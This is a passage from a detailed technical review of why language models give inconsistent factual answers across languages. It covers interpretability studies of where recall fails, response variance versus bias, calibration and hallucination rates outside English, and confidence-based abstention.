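For subjects in Arabic or Tamil, agreement with the English sentence fell steadily through the layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it recovered from the middle layers onwards and then dropped in the last layer. Ai and colleagues call such a drop a bottleneck, and its position depends on the type of model. In the encoder and encoder-decoder models, which are older designs such as XLM-R and mT5, the gap between similar and dissimilar languages narrowed partway through the layers and then widened again.

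Ai and colleagues also removed the subject from the sentences. The agreement scores for dissimilar languages were close to the scores for sentences with no subject, which suggests that the models got little information from an Arabic or Tamil name. This points to an early failure, although an Arabic name may be harder to recognise in an English sentence than in an Arabic one. The scores measure only agreement, so they don't show which ranking was right.

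Unrecognised names are unlikely to be the whole problem. When Bandarkar and colleagues supplied the original spelling, accuracy on questions that crossed scripts rose by only about two points.

### Retrieving the attribute

The logit lens shows which words a vector resembles, but not whether later layers use that information. Activation patching can test this. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a vector from the first run into the same layer of the second, and checks how the second answer changes.

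In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) patched the multilingual models XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, always copying the vector at the last position of an English prompt. The table shows three of their examples, with the kind of answer that copying at certain layers often produced.

| English prompt that supplies the vector | Prompt that receives it | Answer | What the vector already contains |
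|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | The relation (capital), but not the answer |
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es | París | The relation, but not the output language |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es | Berlin | The relation and the output language (English), but not the answer |

In the first row, copying the vector at a later layer gives "Paris", because by then the model has retrieved the answer to the English prompt. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the last position receives the relation first, then the output language, and then the answer. The experiment in the second row did not work in mT5, where the relation and the language arrive at about the same layers.

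The third row is the most relevant to consistency. The Spanish prompt supplies the subject, Alemania, and the vector from the English prompt supplies the request for a capital. Because the two parts work together, the model must represent Germany in much the same way in both languages. But Fierro and colleagues studied only questions that the model answered correctly. EuroLLM correctly answered 2,332 in English and only 42 in Japanese, so they excluded Japanese from the EuroLLM results. Their experiments therefore show how successful recall works, but omit or underrepresent the languages in which recall usually fails.

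Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also looked at failures in *Paths Not Taken*. They asked Llama-3.2-3B about 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, using unfinished sentences such as "The main religion in Thailand is". Before the answer appeared, the logit lens often showed a word for the relation, such as "religion", at the last position. At layer 16 this happened for 43% of English prompts and 33% of prompts in the other languages. The correct answer in English emerged between layers 15 and 21, far more often when the prompt was in English.

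Lu and colleagues also identified the attention heads that matter most for recalling each kind of fact in English. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. Switching off the top five considerably damaged correct answers in the other languages but had almost no effect on wrong ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model gets these questions wrong because it doesn't activate the components that recall facts in English. The damage to correct answers is good evidence that languages share these components. The small effect on wrong answers is weaker evidence that those questions don't activate them, because switching off heads can do little further damage when the model already isn't producing the right answer.

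### Turning the answer into a word

According to *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wendler and colleagues found in a 2024 study that Llama 2 used English internally as a pivot language, meaning that it routed questions through English before answering in the user's language. Llama 2 is now an old model, but this result prompted much of the later work on where multilingual recall fails.

*Lost in Multilinguality* applied the logit lens to LLaMA2-7B, whose training text was 89.7% English, and BLOOM-560M, whose training text was 31.3% English, as they answered KLAR questions. LLaMA2's accuracy ranged from 81% in English to 54% in Chinese, and BLOOM's from 57% in Vietnamese to 32% in Arabic. At each layer, the researchers recorded the correct answer's rank among all vocabulary tokens, in both English and the question's language.

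| | LLaMA2-7B | BLOOM-560M |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 32 | 24 |
| The correct answer starts to rise in both languages | Layer 12 | Layer 15 |
| The English version starts to fall and the other keeps rising | Layer 28 | Layer 19 |

In LLaMA2's middle and upper layers, most top tokens were English whatever the language of the question. In BLOOM, they were a mix of English, French, Spanish, German and other Latin-script languages. The researchers therefore describe these layers as a concept space largely independent of the input language, rather than an English one.

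They also measured how similar the activations were for the same question in two languages, using the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity with English peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers, even for Arabic, and fell in the last ones. Some of this similarity is unrelated to the fact itself. The researchers compared vectors at the last token, which in LLaMA2 is the same colon token in most languages, so similarity was already high in the earliest layers. Similarity also stayed high until layer 12 in LLaMA2 and layer 15 in BLOOM when the two questions had different answers, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain, so before those layers the vectors mainly reflect what kind of fact the question is about.

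When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 had "Ottawa" as its top token in the intermediate layers but answered 多伦多 (Toronto). On average across all wrong answers, the correct answer rose in the middle layers as usual, but the wrong one overtook it in the last few layers. The researchers conclude that errors arise mainly when the model switches to the target language.

The individual examples are persuasive evidence that the model retrieved the correct city and then failed to output it. But the paper traces only 12 of them, all questions about capitals, and does not report how many of the errors follow this pattern.

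The averages are less convincing, because a wrong Chinese answer could overtake the right one in the late layers wherever the error began. Chinese words start to rise in the middle layers but generally overtake English ones only in the last layers, and whichever answer the model gives must rank first by the end. To rule out an earlier error, the researchers would also need to track the wrong answer in English. If "Toronto" was already ahead of "Ottawa" in the middle layers, the model retrieved the wrong city and then translated it correctly.

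A linear shortcut that bypasses the last layers also gives only partial support to this account. The shortcut raised LLaMA2's accuracy by 3.7 points in English, where the model doesn't have to change language, and by an average of 4.7 points in the other languages. Most of the improvement may therefore come from fixing some other problem in the last layers.

The logit lens is also limited in practice because it reads one token at a time. LLaMA2's top token at layer 30 was the correct answer to 43% of the English questions, about half the accuracy of its complete answers. Multi-token names probably explain much of this difference.

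### Does the model translate at all?

The patching results of Fierro and colleagues suggest that XGLM and EuroLLM set the output language before they find the answer, which would let them retrieve the word in that language directly. If they found the answer first and chose its language afterwards, copying the vector from "France's capital is" into "La capital de Alemania es" should often have produced "París", the English prompt's answer in Spanish, but it rarely did.

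The training data may explain the difference, since Llama models learn mostly from English, while the developers of XGLM and EuroLLM aimed for a broader mix. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested the effect of the mix by training models on different proportions of English. The researchers approximated each model's computations with features, which are patterns of activation that are easier to interpret than individual neurons. The models processed equivalent questions in different languages through similar internal circuits, even when no language dominated the training text. Changing a few very common features in the last layers changed the output language. This suggests that such models have a late, language-specific stage, but it doesn't resolve the conflict with the patching results.

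Some late errors are correct answers in the wrong language. *PolyFact* (2026) applied a similar layer-by-layer analysis to OLMo-2, a mainly English model, and found that the model sometimes gave an English name when the question called for one in another Latin-script language. The paper suggests that the model either can't find the translation or relies too heavily on English. For example, a strict grader would mark "Munich" wrong in a Spanish answer because the usual Spanish name is "Múnich".

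### How many errors come from each stage

Lu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, which gave 508 correct answers and 1,877 wrong ones in the five languages other than English. They used the logit lens at layer 21 to sort the wrong answers. In 21.7% of them, the correct English answer was the top token at that layer, so the failure came later. They treat the other 78.3% as failures to retrieve the fact.

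The split depends on the layer. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often the correct English answer was the top token.

| Layer | Questions answered wrongly (%) | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 55 |
| 21 | 22 | 76 |
| 22 | 25 | 80 |
| 25 | 25 | 70 |
| 26 | 51 | 55 |
| 27 | 43 | 55 |

The late share of errors stays between a fifth and a quarter from layer 21 to layer 25. The jump at layer 26 is harder to interpret. Some of the additional cases may be ones where the model was about to answer in English, as OLMo-2 sometimes did. Others may be false matches, because Lu and colleagues counted any token that occurs within the English answer as a match, such as "in" for "Latin".

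The lens also misses some facts that the model has retrieved. In 24% of the questions that the model answered correctly, the English answer was not the top token at layer 21. If the lens missed the same proportion of retrieved facts when the model answered wrongly, the late share would be about 29% instead of 22%.

A more serious problem is that the early group includes facts the model doesn't know in any language, which are errors but not failures of consistency. *Lost in Multilinguality* set out to study questions that the model answers correctly in English and wrongly in another language. This favours late failures, because the model can retrieve those facts from an English prompt. Lu and colleagues counted every wrong answer, which favours early failures. If the model also got half of the 1,470 early failures wrong in English, late failures would make up 36% of the errors left after excluding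 those. Late failures would outnumber early ones only if the model had also missed more than 72% of the early group in English.

The wording of the prompts may also have contributed to the early failures. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the model correctly completed only 21% of unfinished sentences when given no examples. Accuracy rose substantially when they put five solved examples in the same language before each sentence. These examples covered other facts and couldn't supply the missing answer, so in many cases the model had probably stored the fact but failed to infer what kind of answer the sentence needed. A chatbot trained to answer questions should make this mistake less often.

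Lu and colleagues also tested their two explanations by changing the model's activations. They took its average activations while it translated words, subtracted its average activations while it recalled facts, and added the difference at layer 21. On questions where the model had found the English answer, this raised the share it answered correctly from 40% to 68%. The effect was largest in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It was smaller in French and Spanish because the model already converted more of its English answers into those languages. A second vector, added at layer 3 to strengthen recall, made the correct English answer appear more often in the middle layers.

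With both vectors, accuracy rose by 19 points on average and by almost 38 points in the weakest language. Both stages therefore cause some of the errors, and the late stage matters more when the language's script differs from that of English. But accuracy started at about 21%, so the average gain removed only about a quarter of the errors. Some of the rest may come from unknown facts, unfamiliar names and words that the model can't translate. When Lu and colleagues asked the model directly to translate the answers from English, it was right only 56% of the time.

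For Llama-3.2-3B, the evidence suggests that early failure is the more common cause of errors, though late failure causes a substantial minority. *Lost in Multilinguality* gives no comparable count for LLaMA2-7B, so the two papers contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest. Patching could separate the two causes more cleanly. A researcher could take facts that a model gets right in English and wrong in Japanese, and copy the English activations for the subject into the Japanese prompt. If this corrected the answer, the model had failed to recognise the subject; otherwise, the failure occurred later in the network.

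### Larger models

The best evidence from a commercial model comes from Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which traces the features that lead from a particular prompt to a particular answer. Anthropic reports that English, French and Chinese share some features, and takes this as a sign of "a degree of conceptual universality". According to Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the detailed paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, shows that the same prompt in three languages uses similar circuits. A language-independent core is therefore not limited to small research models. But similar circuits for one prompt don't show how often the model fails to retrieve a fact in Chinese that it can retrieve in English.

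Manev's measurements show that larger open models from 2025 still give inconsistent answers, but answer frequencies alone can't identify the layer responsible. Models that reason before they answer are harder to analyse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, reasons mostly in English, so it can write an English answer first and translate it later. Analysing the layers behind a single token would miss most of that process.

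### Do shared layers mean shared facts?

Similar activations in the middle layers don't prove that two languages share a single store of facts. A model can use the same procedure and the same lookup components to answer a question about a capital in both languages, and still give different answers because the subject's name produces a different vector in each. In the ROME formula, the model would be using the same matrix with different keys. The similarity of 0.8 in *Lost in Multilinguality* doesn't rule this out, because it was measured at the last token of the prompt, not at the subject.

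Ai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their measurements, similarity between the activations for English and mixed sentences followed a different pattern across the layers than agreement between the answers did. They suggest that similar representations may be necessary for consistency but not sufficient.

The patching experiments are stronger evidence of sharing because they show that a model can combine a subject from one language with a request from another. But they show this only for facts the model recalls correctly in both languages, which are likely to be common. The editing experiments by Ifergan and colleagues covered facts the model recalled correctly in at least one language, and few of those edits carried over from one script to another. Both results are possible in the same model if it connects famous subjects across languages but ties rarer ones to the script in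 which they appeared in its training data.

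## Whether the model holds a different answer or is only less certain

A model that gets a question wrong in Hindi may get it right if the user asks again. Suppose a model always answers ten questions correctly in German but averages 60% on them in Hindi. It might get six right on every attempt and four wrong on every attempt, or it might get each of the ten right on 60% of attempts. The HAT score is 60% in both cases. But if a researcher asks each question many times and keeps the most frequent answer, Hindi accuracy stays at 60% in the first case and approaches 100% in the second.

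In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that cross-lingual errors in current large models mostly look like lower certainty about the same answer rather than a different answer. They call an error biased if the model's most probable answer differs between the two languages, and unbiased if the most probable answer is the same but the model gives it less often. This conflicts with *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, which attributes the gap to a failure to transfer knowledge.

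Piratla and colleagues' main example is a question about when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation, was founded. The answer, 1992, comes from an article that exists only in the Hindi Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers correctly and confidently in Hindi but often gets the year wrong in Hebrew. The researchers sampled a hundred answers in each language and found that the Hebrew answers scattered around 1992, as expected if the model were only less certain. If it couldn't recognise the name in Hebrew, or couldn't retrieve what it had learned from Hindi text, the years it gave should have been close to random.

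### Two kinds of error under repeated sampling

Piratla and colleagues describe the scores that a model gives to the possible answers as follows:

source scores = α_s × z_s

target scores = α_t × z_s (unbiased) or α_t × z_b (biased)

Here z_s and z_b are lists of relative scores with different top answers. α_s and α_t set how far apart the scores are, like the inverse of the softmax temperature, so a smaller α spreads the probability more evenly. For a given model, each question in each target language is either biased or unbiased, and π is the unbiased share.

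Repeated sampling affects the two kinds of error differently. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, the top one has a probability of 0.9 in the source language and 0.5 in the target language, and the other nine share the rest equally.

| Top answer in the two languages | Chance that single answers match | Chance that the most frequent answers match |
|---|---|---|
| Same (unbiased) | 46% | Approaches 100% with more samples |
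| Different (biased) | 6% | Approaches 0% with more samples |

Lowering the temperature would reduce the spread with less computation than pooling several answers, but it gave misleading results. On the Kreeda Bharti question, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1986 every time at temperature zero. At the default temperature, its answers averaged 1991.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years. When asked in what year Lake Fucino was declared drained (1878), it always answered 1870 at temperature zero and averaged 1875 at temperature one. At temperature zero, a model that reasons before it answers takes the most probable token at every step, and those tokens don't necessarily lead to its most probable answer. Piratla and colleagues therefore kept the default temperature and pooled ten answers per question.

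The average of 1991.7 is some evidence of bias, but the paper defines bias by comparing the most frequent answers, not the averages. Answers could average almost exactly 1992 even if the model rarely gave that year.

### How far confidence carries over

Piratla and colleagues also prove that, for unbiased cases, confidence in the source language guarantees some confidence in the target language. Confidence here means the probability of the top answer. Let c be the source confidence, m the number of possible answers and γ the ratio α_t / α_s, which lies between 0 and 1. Then

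target confidence ≥ 1 / (1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − c) / c)^γ)

Suppose there are ten possible answers, the ratio is 0.5 and the source confidence is 0.9. In the worst case, the other nine answers share the remaining 0.1 equally, so the top answer is 81 times as probable as each of them. Halving the scores reduces this factor to its square root, 9. The top answer is then only as probable as the other nine combined, so its probability falls to 0.5. With a source confidence of 0.99, the worst-case probability is about 0.77.

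A model that gives the right answer nine times out of ten in Hindi could give it only half the time in Hebrew, without favouring any other answer. Sampling ten answers in Hebrew and taking the most common would usually recover it, since in this example the right answer is the most common, with no tie, about 91% of the time.

The guarantee is weak when there are many possible answers. With 1,000 possible answers, a source confidence of 0.9 guarantees only 0.09. Most questions have few plausible answers, so the actual figure should be higher.

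The theorem implies that agreement between languages should rise with the model's confidence in the source language, and Piratla and colleagues found that it did. However, biased errors could produce the same pattern. Facts that a model states confidently in Hindi are probably better known, so the model is more likely to have learned them separately in Hebrew.

### How much of the gap comes from spread

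Piratla and colleagues estimate that π is about 90% on ECLeKTic, the benchmark of facts from single-language Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten answers per question in each language from models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector. For each question, they measured the distance between the average vector in the source language and the average across the eleven target languages. Even equivalent answers differ in wording, so they used the typical distance between correct answers as a baseline. They counted a question as unbiased if its distance was within the margin of error of that baseline.

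Like the similarity scores of Xing and colleagues, this method can miss contradictions, because contradictory answers may have very similar vectors. Averaging over eleven languages can also hide a stable wrong answer in one or two of them.

A more basic problem is that the 90% refers to all questions, including those the model answers correctly in both languages, so it doesn't mean that spread causes 90% of the accuracy gap. The table gives accuracy from single answers, before any pooling.

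| Model | Correct in source language (%) | Correct in target languages (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9 | 49.0 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 58.9 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1 | 36.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 58.6 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 | 30.9 | 13.4 |

Suppose 10% of GPT-5's cases are biased and its source answer is right in 64.6% of them, the same as overall. If it gets every biased case wrong in the target language, it loses about 6.5 points, which is more than the whole gap. By the same calculation, bias would account for about 6 of the 11 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4 of the 13 for DeepSeek-R1. With a π of 90%, bias could therefore cause anything from a small part of the gap to all of it.

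Questions whose answer is a year provide better evidence, because a simple program can compare years without vectors or a language model as judge. On these questions, accuracy in the target languages rose as Piratla and colleagues pooled more answers. With ten answers pooled, the remaining gap between source and target languages was no longer statistically significant in three of four models. This directly supports their view, but only about 18% of ECLeKTic questions, roughly 70, ask for a year. With so few questions, source accuracy has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the test could easily miss a gap of several points.

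The second estimate, 95%, comes from academic multiple-choice questions (MMLU) with answer options in a mix of languages. These questions test recognition more than recall. The calculation also counts a changed top answer as only part of a mismatch. For example, if the probability of the source's top answer falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and another answer becomes more likely, the question counts as 0.2 of a mismatch.

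Some of the biased cases are probably due to faults in the benchmark. Piratla and colleagues checked a few by hand and found translation errors. A Chinese question about the Rock Basement festival called it "Rock Cellar", and a Japanese one asked when the Sarwadharma inscription was "published" rather than issued. Removing such questions would raise π, though a few examples aren't enough to estimate by how much.

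### Errors that repeated sampling can't fix

Smaller models make many errors that sampling doesn't cause. In the Persian experiment in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, the model got 60% of the facts it had right in English wrong in Persian, even though the experiment always took the highest-scoring candidate. Wording made little difference either, since accuracy varied by at most 5.2 points between the test sentences.

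*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also counted the most probable option as the model's answer, testing eight families of models on a human-translated version of MMLU. A small Llama 3 model chose the right option for 61% of questions in English and an average of 41% in 14 other languages. If the model were only less certain in those languages, the same options would still come first, so it must have ranked the options differently. Some of these questions require reasoning as well as recall, so the drop isn't purely a loss of facts.

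In the terms of Piratla and colleagues, these errors are biased, but the model need not strongly favor a different answer. A model that has no knowledge of the answer to a Persian question still ranks one candidate first, perhaps by a tiny margin. Their framework divides errors into two kinds, with no separate category for ignorance, and ten samples can't always identify it. If the top answer has a probability of 0.12 and nine others share the rest equally, a researcher would need over a thousand samples to be reasonably sure that the top answer is more probable than even one of the others.

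Script alone doesn't explain why the large models seem to differ from the small ones. Piratla and colleagues repeated their analysis with English, Chinese, Hebrew and Indonesian, where most pairs use different scripts, and found the same trend as in the full set. The rarity of the subjects doesn't explain it either. Most subjects in the Persian experiment are famous, whereas ECLeKTic uses topics that only one of its 12 Wikipedia editions covers. Within the Persian experiment, though, facts about rarer subjects transferred less often.

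Model size is a more plausible explanation, since the Persian experiment used a very small model. Thinking, which the large models could use, may matter as much. A model that thinks can take a different route to the fact on each attempt, so it sometimes succeeds where it would otherwise fail every time. This would fit the large improvement that Bajpai and colleagues found when Gemini 2.5 Flash could think before it answered. The experiments also differ in how well they controlled the training text, since the large models may have been trained on text about some ECLeKTic subjects in the target language. Sampling one family of models at several sizes, with and without thinking, would help separate these explanations.

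### Reducing the spread

Piratla and colleagues don't know what makes answers more variable in the target language, but names seem to play a large part. When they kept names in their original spelling and translated the rest of the question, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy lost in the target language, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. This effect is much larger than the two-point gain Bandarkar and colleagues got by adding the original name to the model's reasoning, but the models were different, and a foreign name inside a question also hints at the source language.

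Unfamiliar spelling doesn't always prevent recall. Gemini correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, a Hindu pilgrimage site, in almost every language, although Piratla and colleagues found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean. Across ECLeKTic, the number of languages in which a name appeared was a poor predictor of the number in which the model answered correctly.

Pooling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as asking once. Piratla and colleagues instead put up to five translations of the question in a single prompt, leaving out any in the script of the source language. Using five translations reduced the gap in every model except GPT-5 mini, which ended up performing slightly better in the target languages than in the source language.

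| Model | Gap without translations (points) | Gap with five translations (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.4 | 8.5 |

Translations may help for reasons other than reducing spread. Several spellings of a name make it easier to identify, even if none is the original. But with Hebrew and Indonesian, all four Gemini and GPT models got a smaller share of questions right in both languages when given five translations. GPT-5's share fell from 46.6% to 31.0%, though this comparison uses few questions. The translations came from the benchmark, so an ordinary system would have to produce its own, which would introduce new errors.

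### Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

Lower certainty does less harm if the user can see it. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the mismatch:

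calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in German and in Hindi, and its confidence takes only two values in each language.

| | German | Hindi, overconfident | Hindi, well calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 answers | 90% confidence, 45 right | 90% confidence, 30 right | 60% confidence, 30 right |
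| Other 50 answers | 60% confidence, 30 right | 60% confidence, 20 right | 40% confidence, 20 right |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 25 points | 0 |

In the overconfident version, the first group is off by 30 points and the second by 20, for an average of 25. The two Hindi versions are equally accurate, but only the second shows the user that its answers are less reliable than the German ones.

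A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right half the time and assigns 50% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance.

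The argument of Piratla and colleagues implies that unbiased errors should make a model underconfident about its top answer in the target language. If changing the language lowers the probability of the top answer but leaves that answer the same, its accuracy doesn't change. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time at 90% confidence in Hindi, and its confidence drops to 50% in Hebrew, it would still be right 90% of the time.

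### Calibration outside English

*MlingConf* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, measured confidence in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai. It used three methods: calculating confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, asking the model whether its own answer was true, and asking it to state its confidence as a number. Averaged over these methods and four sets of questions, GPT-3.5's calibration error was 23% in English, about 30% in Chinese, Japanese and French, and 41% in Thai. But its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was between 68% and 71% in every language. Adjusting the confidence scale for each language might therefore have corrected much of the calibration error.

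Llama 3.1 8B was no better calibrated in English than in French, with a calibration error of 23% in both. Xue and colleagues found that accuracy and confidence estimates for questions about a country's culture, history or geography were best in that country's language.

Zhou and colleagues tested newer models and more languages, and also found a gap in most of them. The table gives results on the translated MMLU questions for five of the eight model families. The models all had between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

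| Model family | Calibration error, English (%) | Calibration error, other languages (%) | AUROC, English (%) | AUROC, other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 80.4 | 64.1 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 74.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 78.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| Olmo 3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 64.7 | 56.4 |

Training on more languages may narrow the gap in calibration error between English and other languages. Qwen3's training data covers 119 languages, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5, and its gap was less than a third as large. But its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, was still about 9 points lower outside English, so rescaling confidence scores would not solve the whole problem.

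Low calibration error can also be misleading in a language where the model has low accuracy. Llama 3's calibration error in Yoruba was only 8%, but its accuracy was 27%, little better than guessing among four options. Its confidence was low, as it should have been, so it was of little use for choosing which answers to trust.

Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, as the theory of unbiased errors predicts, but it fits the theory only partly because its top answers were also less accurate there. Aya, a family designed for multilingual use, was instead overconfident in every language tested. Across those languages, its average confidence was 77% and its accuracy was 49%.

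Zhou and colleagues also gave Llama 3 open questions. Its average calibration error over four measures of confidence was 18% in English and 35% in other languages. In most of these languages, probabilities read from a layer shortly before the last one matched accuracy better than the final probabilities did. Choosing suitable layers for each language lowered Llama 3's error on the multiple-choice questions from 22% to 6%. On open questions, the same method helped less, reducing the error in other languages from 26% to 21% and slightly increasing it in English. The method also requires access to the model's activations and some test questions in each language.

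Further training can widen the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) measured models' confidence before and after they were trained to follow instructions, using examples in high-resource languages. Confidence also rose in low-resource languages, where accuracy improved little or not at all. The paper reports that label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than fully certain of the right answer, reduced this mismatch without any examples in low-resource languages.

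### Do models invent more in some languages?

Calibration studies usually cover short answers. In longer answers, an uncertain model can leave out a detail or invent one. Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations, which are invented or unsupported statements, are more common in low-resource languages.

*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) compared biographies written in 19 languages by Llama, Qwen and Aya models with Wikipedia. Hallucination rates differed, especially between high- and low-resource languages. But a larger study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), found no correlation between hallucination rate and resource level. It tested 11 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters in 30 languages, on more than 51,000 questions based on Wikipedia articles.

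Checking that much text by hand would have been too expensive, so they trained a detector to mark hallucinated tokens and corrected for its errors:

hallucination rate = (precision × tokens flagged) / (recall × all tokens)

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. If a detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, about 60 of the flags are correct. Those 60 are 75% of all hallucinated tokens, so the estimated total is 80, or 8% of the text.

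Average hallucination rates ranged from 7% to 12% across models. Sindhi had the lowest rate of any language, at 5.8%, and Hebrew the highest, at 16.8%, although Hebrew has far more text online. Models wrote longer answers in high-resource languages, so they produced more hallucinated tokens in total, but not a higher share. Models that officially support more languages had higher rates (a correlation of 0.88 across six model families), but six families are too few to show that language coverage is the cause.

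The ranking of individual languages is less reliable. Ul Islam and colleagues had human labels for only five languages, which did not include Sindhi or Hebrew. For the rest, they estimated the detector's precision and recall from errors inserted by GPT-4, which the detector found more easily than the errors people had marked. In the five languages, the corrected rates were similar with both kinds of label, but that doesn't establish the detector's accuracy in Sindhi. The questions also came from each language's own Wikipedia, so those in Sindhi may have been easier.

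Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, compared English, German, Danish and Icelandic and found higher hallucination rates in the lower-resource languages. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of their five models, hallucinated at least once in up to 60% of its answers, with the highest rate in Icelandic. Larger models generally did better. This measure counts answers instead of tokens, but answer length probably doesn't explain the conflict with ul Islam and colleagues. If models write less in lower-resource languages, their Icelandic answers should have had fewer chances to contain an error.

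### Detecting questions the model can't answer

A model may have some internal sign that it can't answer a question, even if its reply sounds confident. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, looked for such signs using questions with true or false premises. "When did Google release ChatGPT?" has a false premise, and replacing Google with OpenAI makes it true. They translated the questions from English into seven Asian languages and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations to tell the two kinds apart.

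Probes trained on one language also worked on others, especially in the middle and upper-middle layers. In the layer of Qwen2.5-7B where they transferred best, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate in English and 79% in Khmer. Aligning the activations of two languages with a linear transformation recovered much of the accuracy lost in such transfers. The model therefore represents false premises in a partly similar way in different languages.

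Its answers varied much more. The table shows how often two models handled false-premise questions correctly, before and after Xiao and colleagues added a hint that the premise might be false.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-72B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30.6 → 41.5 | 58.5 → 72.1 |
| Vietnamese | 19.7 → 44.2 | 61.9 → 68.0 |
| Khmer | 8.2 → 11.6 | 33.3 → 44.9 |
| Lao | 0.7 → 2.0 | 31.3 → 38.1 |

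Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models don't make full use of what they represent internally. The gains from the hint are weaker evidence for this than the probes, because the hint reveals part of the answer. A fair test would also check how often the hint makes a model reject a true premise. In Khmer and Lao the hint helped the smaller model very little, which suggests the model had more basic trouble with the questions. The larger model did far better in both languages, but the gap with English remained.

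### When to decline to answer

Abstention means declining to answer because the model doesn't know. A simple policy is to answer only when confidence is above a threshold. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 and abstaining scores 0, answering is worthwhile only when

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 > 0, so p > 0.75

In the earlier example, a threshold of 75% lets through the first 50 answers in both German and Hindi, although the model is overconfident in Hindi. The German answers earn 45 − 15 = 30 points, and the Hindi ones earn 30 − 60 = −30. The system declines equally often in both languages but serves Hindi speakers much worse. An underconfident model withholds answers that it would have got right.

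*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) reports this failure in models that developers have fine-tuned to output a probability for each option, so that other software can apply a threshold. Some systems use confidence to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) notes that earlier findings of poorer calibration outside English cast doubt on this use too. Setting a separate threshold for each language would help, but it requires questions with known answers in that language.

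*Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) describes an early abstention method designed for many languages, which uses the model's own criticism instead of a numerical threshold. The model proposes an answer, comments on it in three other languages and then decides whether to abstain. The method favours languages related to that of the question, because their different cultural contexts may reveal gaps in the model's knowledge. A comparison with randomly chosen languages tests whether the relationship matters.

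Later studies have looked for signals that don't depend on the model's ability to criticise itself in a weak language, such as the probes of Xiao and colleagues and the layer selection of Zhou and colleagues. Repeated sampling provides another signal and also works with commercial models. If a model answers a question ten times in Hebrew and its most frequent answer appears only three times, the system can withhold that answer. This can catch errors when the answers vary widely, but not when the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times.

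## When the training sources themselves disagree

A model can also give different answers in two languages because the texts it learned from contradict each other. If Russian sources mostly call Crimea Russian and Ukrainian sources mostly call it Ukrainian, a model that repeats each version in the matching language has learned two conflicting claims and associates each with a language, rather than failing to transfer a fact. Better cross-lingual transfer would make both claims available in both languages, but it wouldn't determine which one the model gives.

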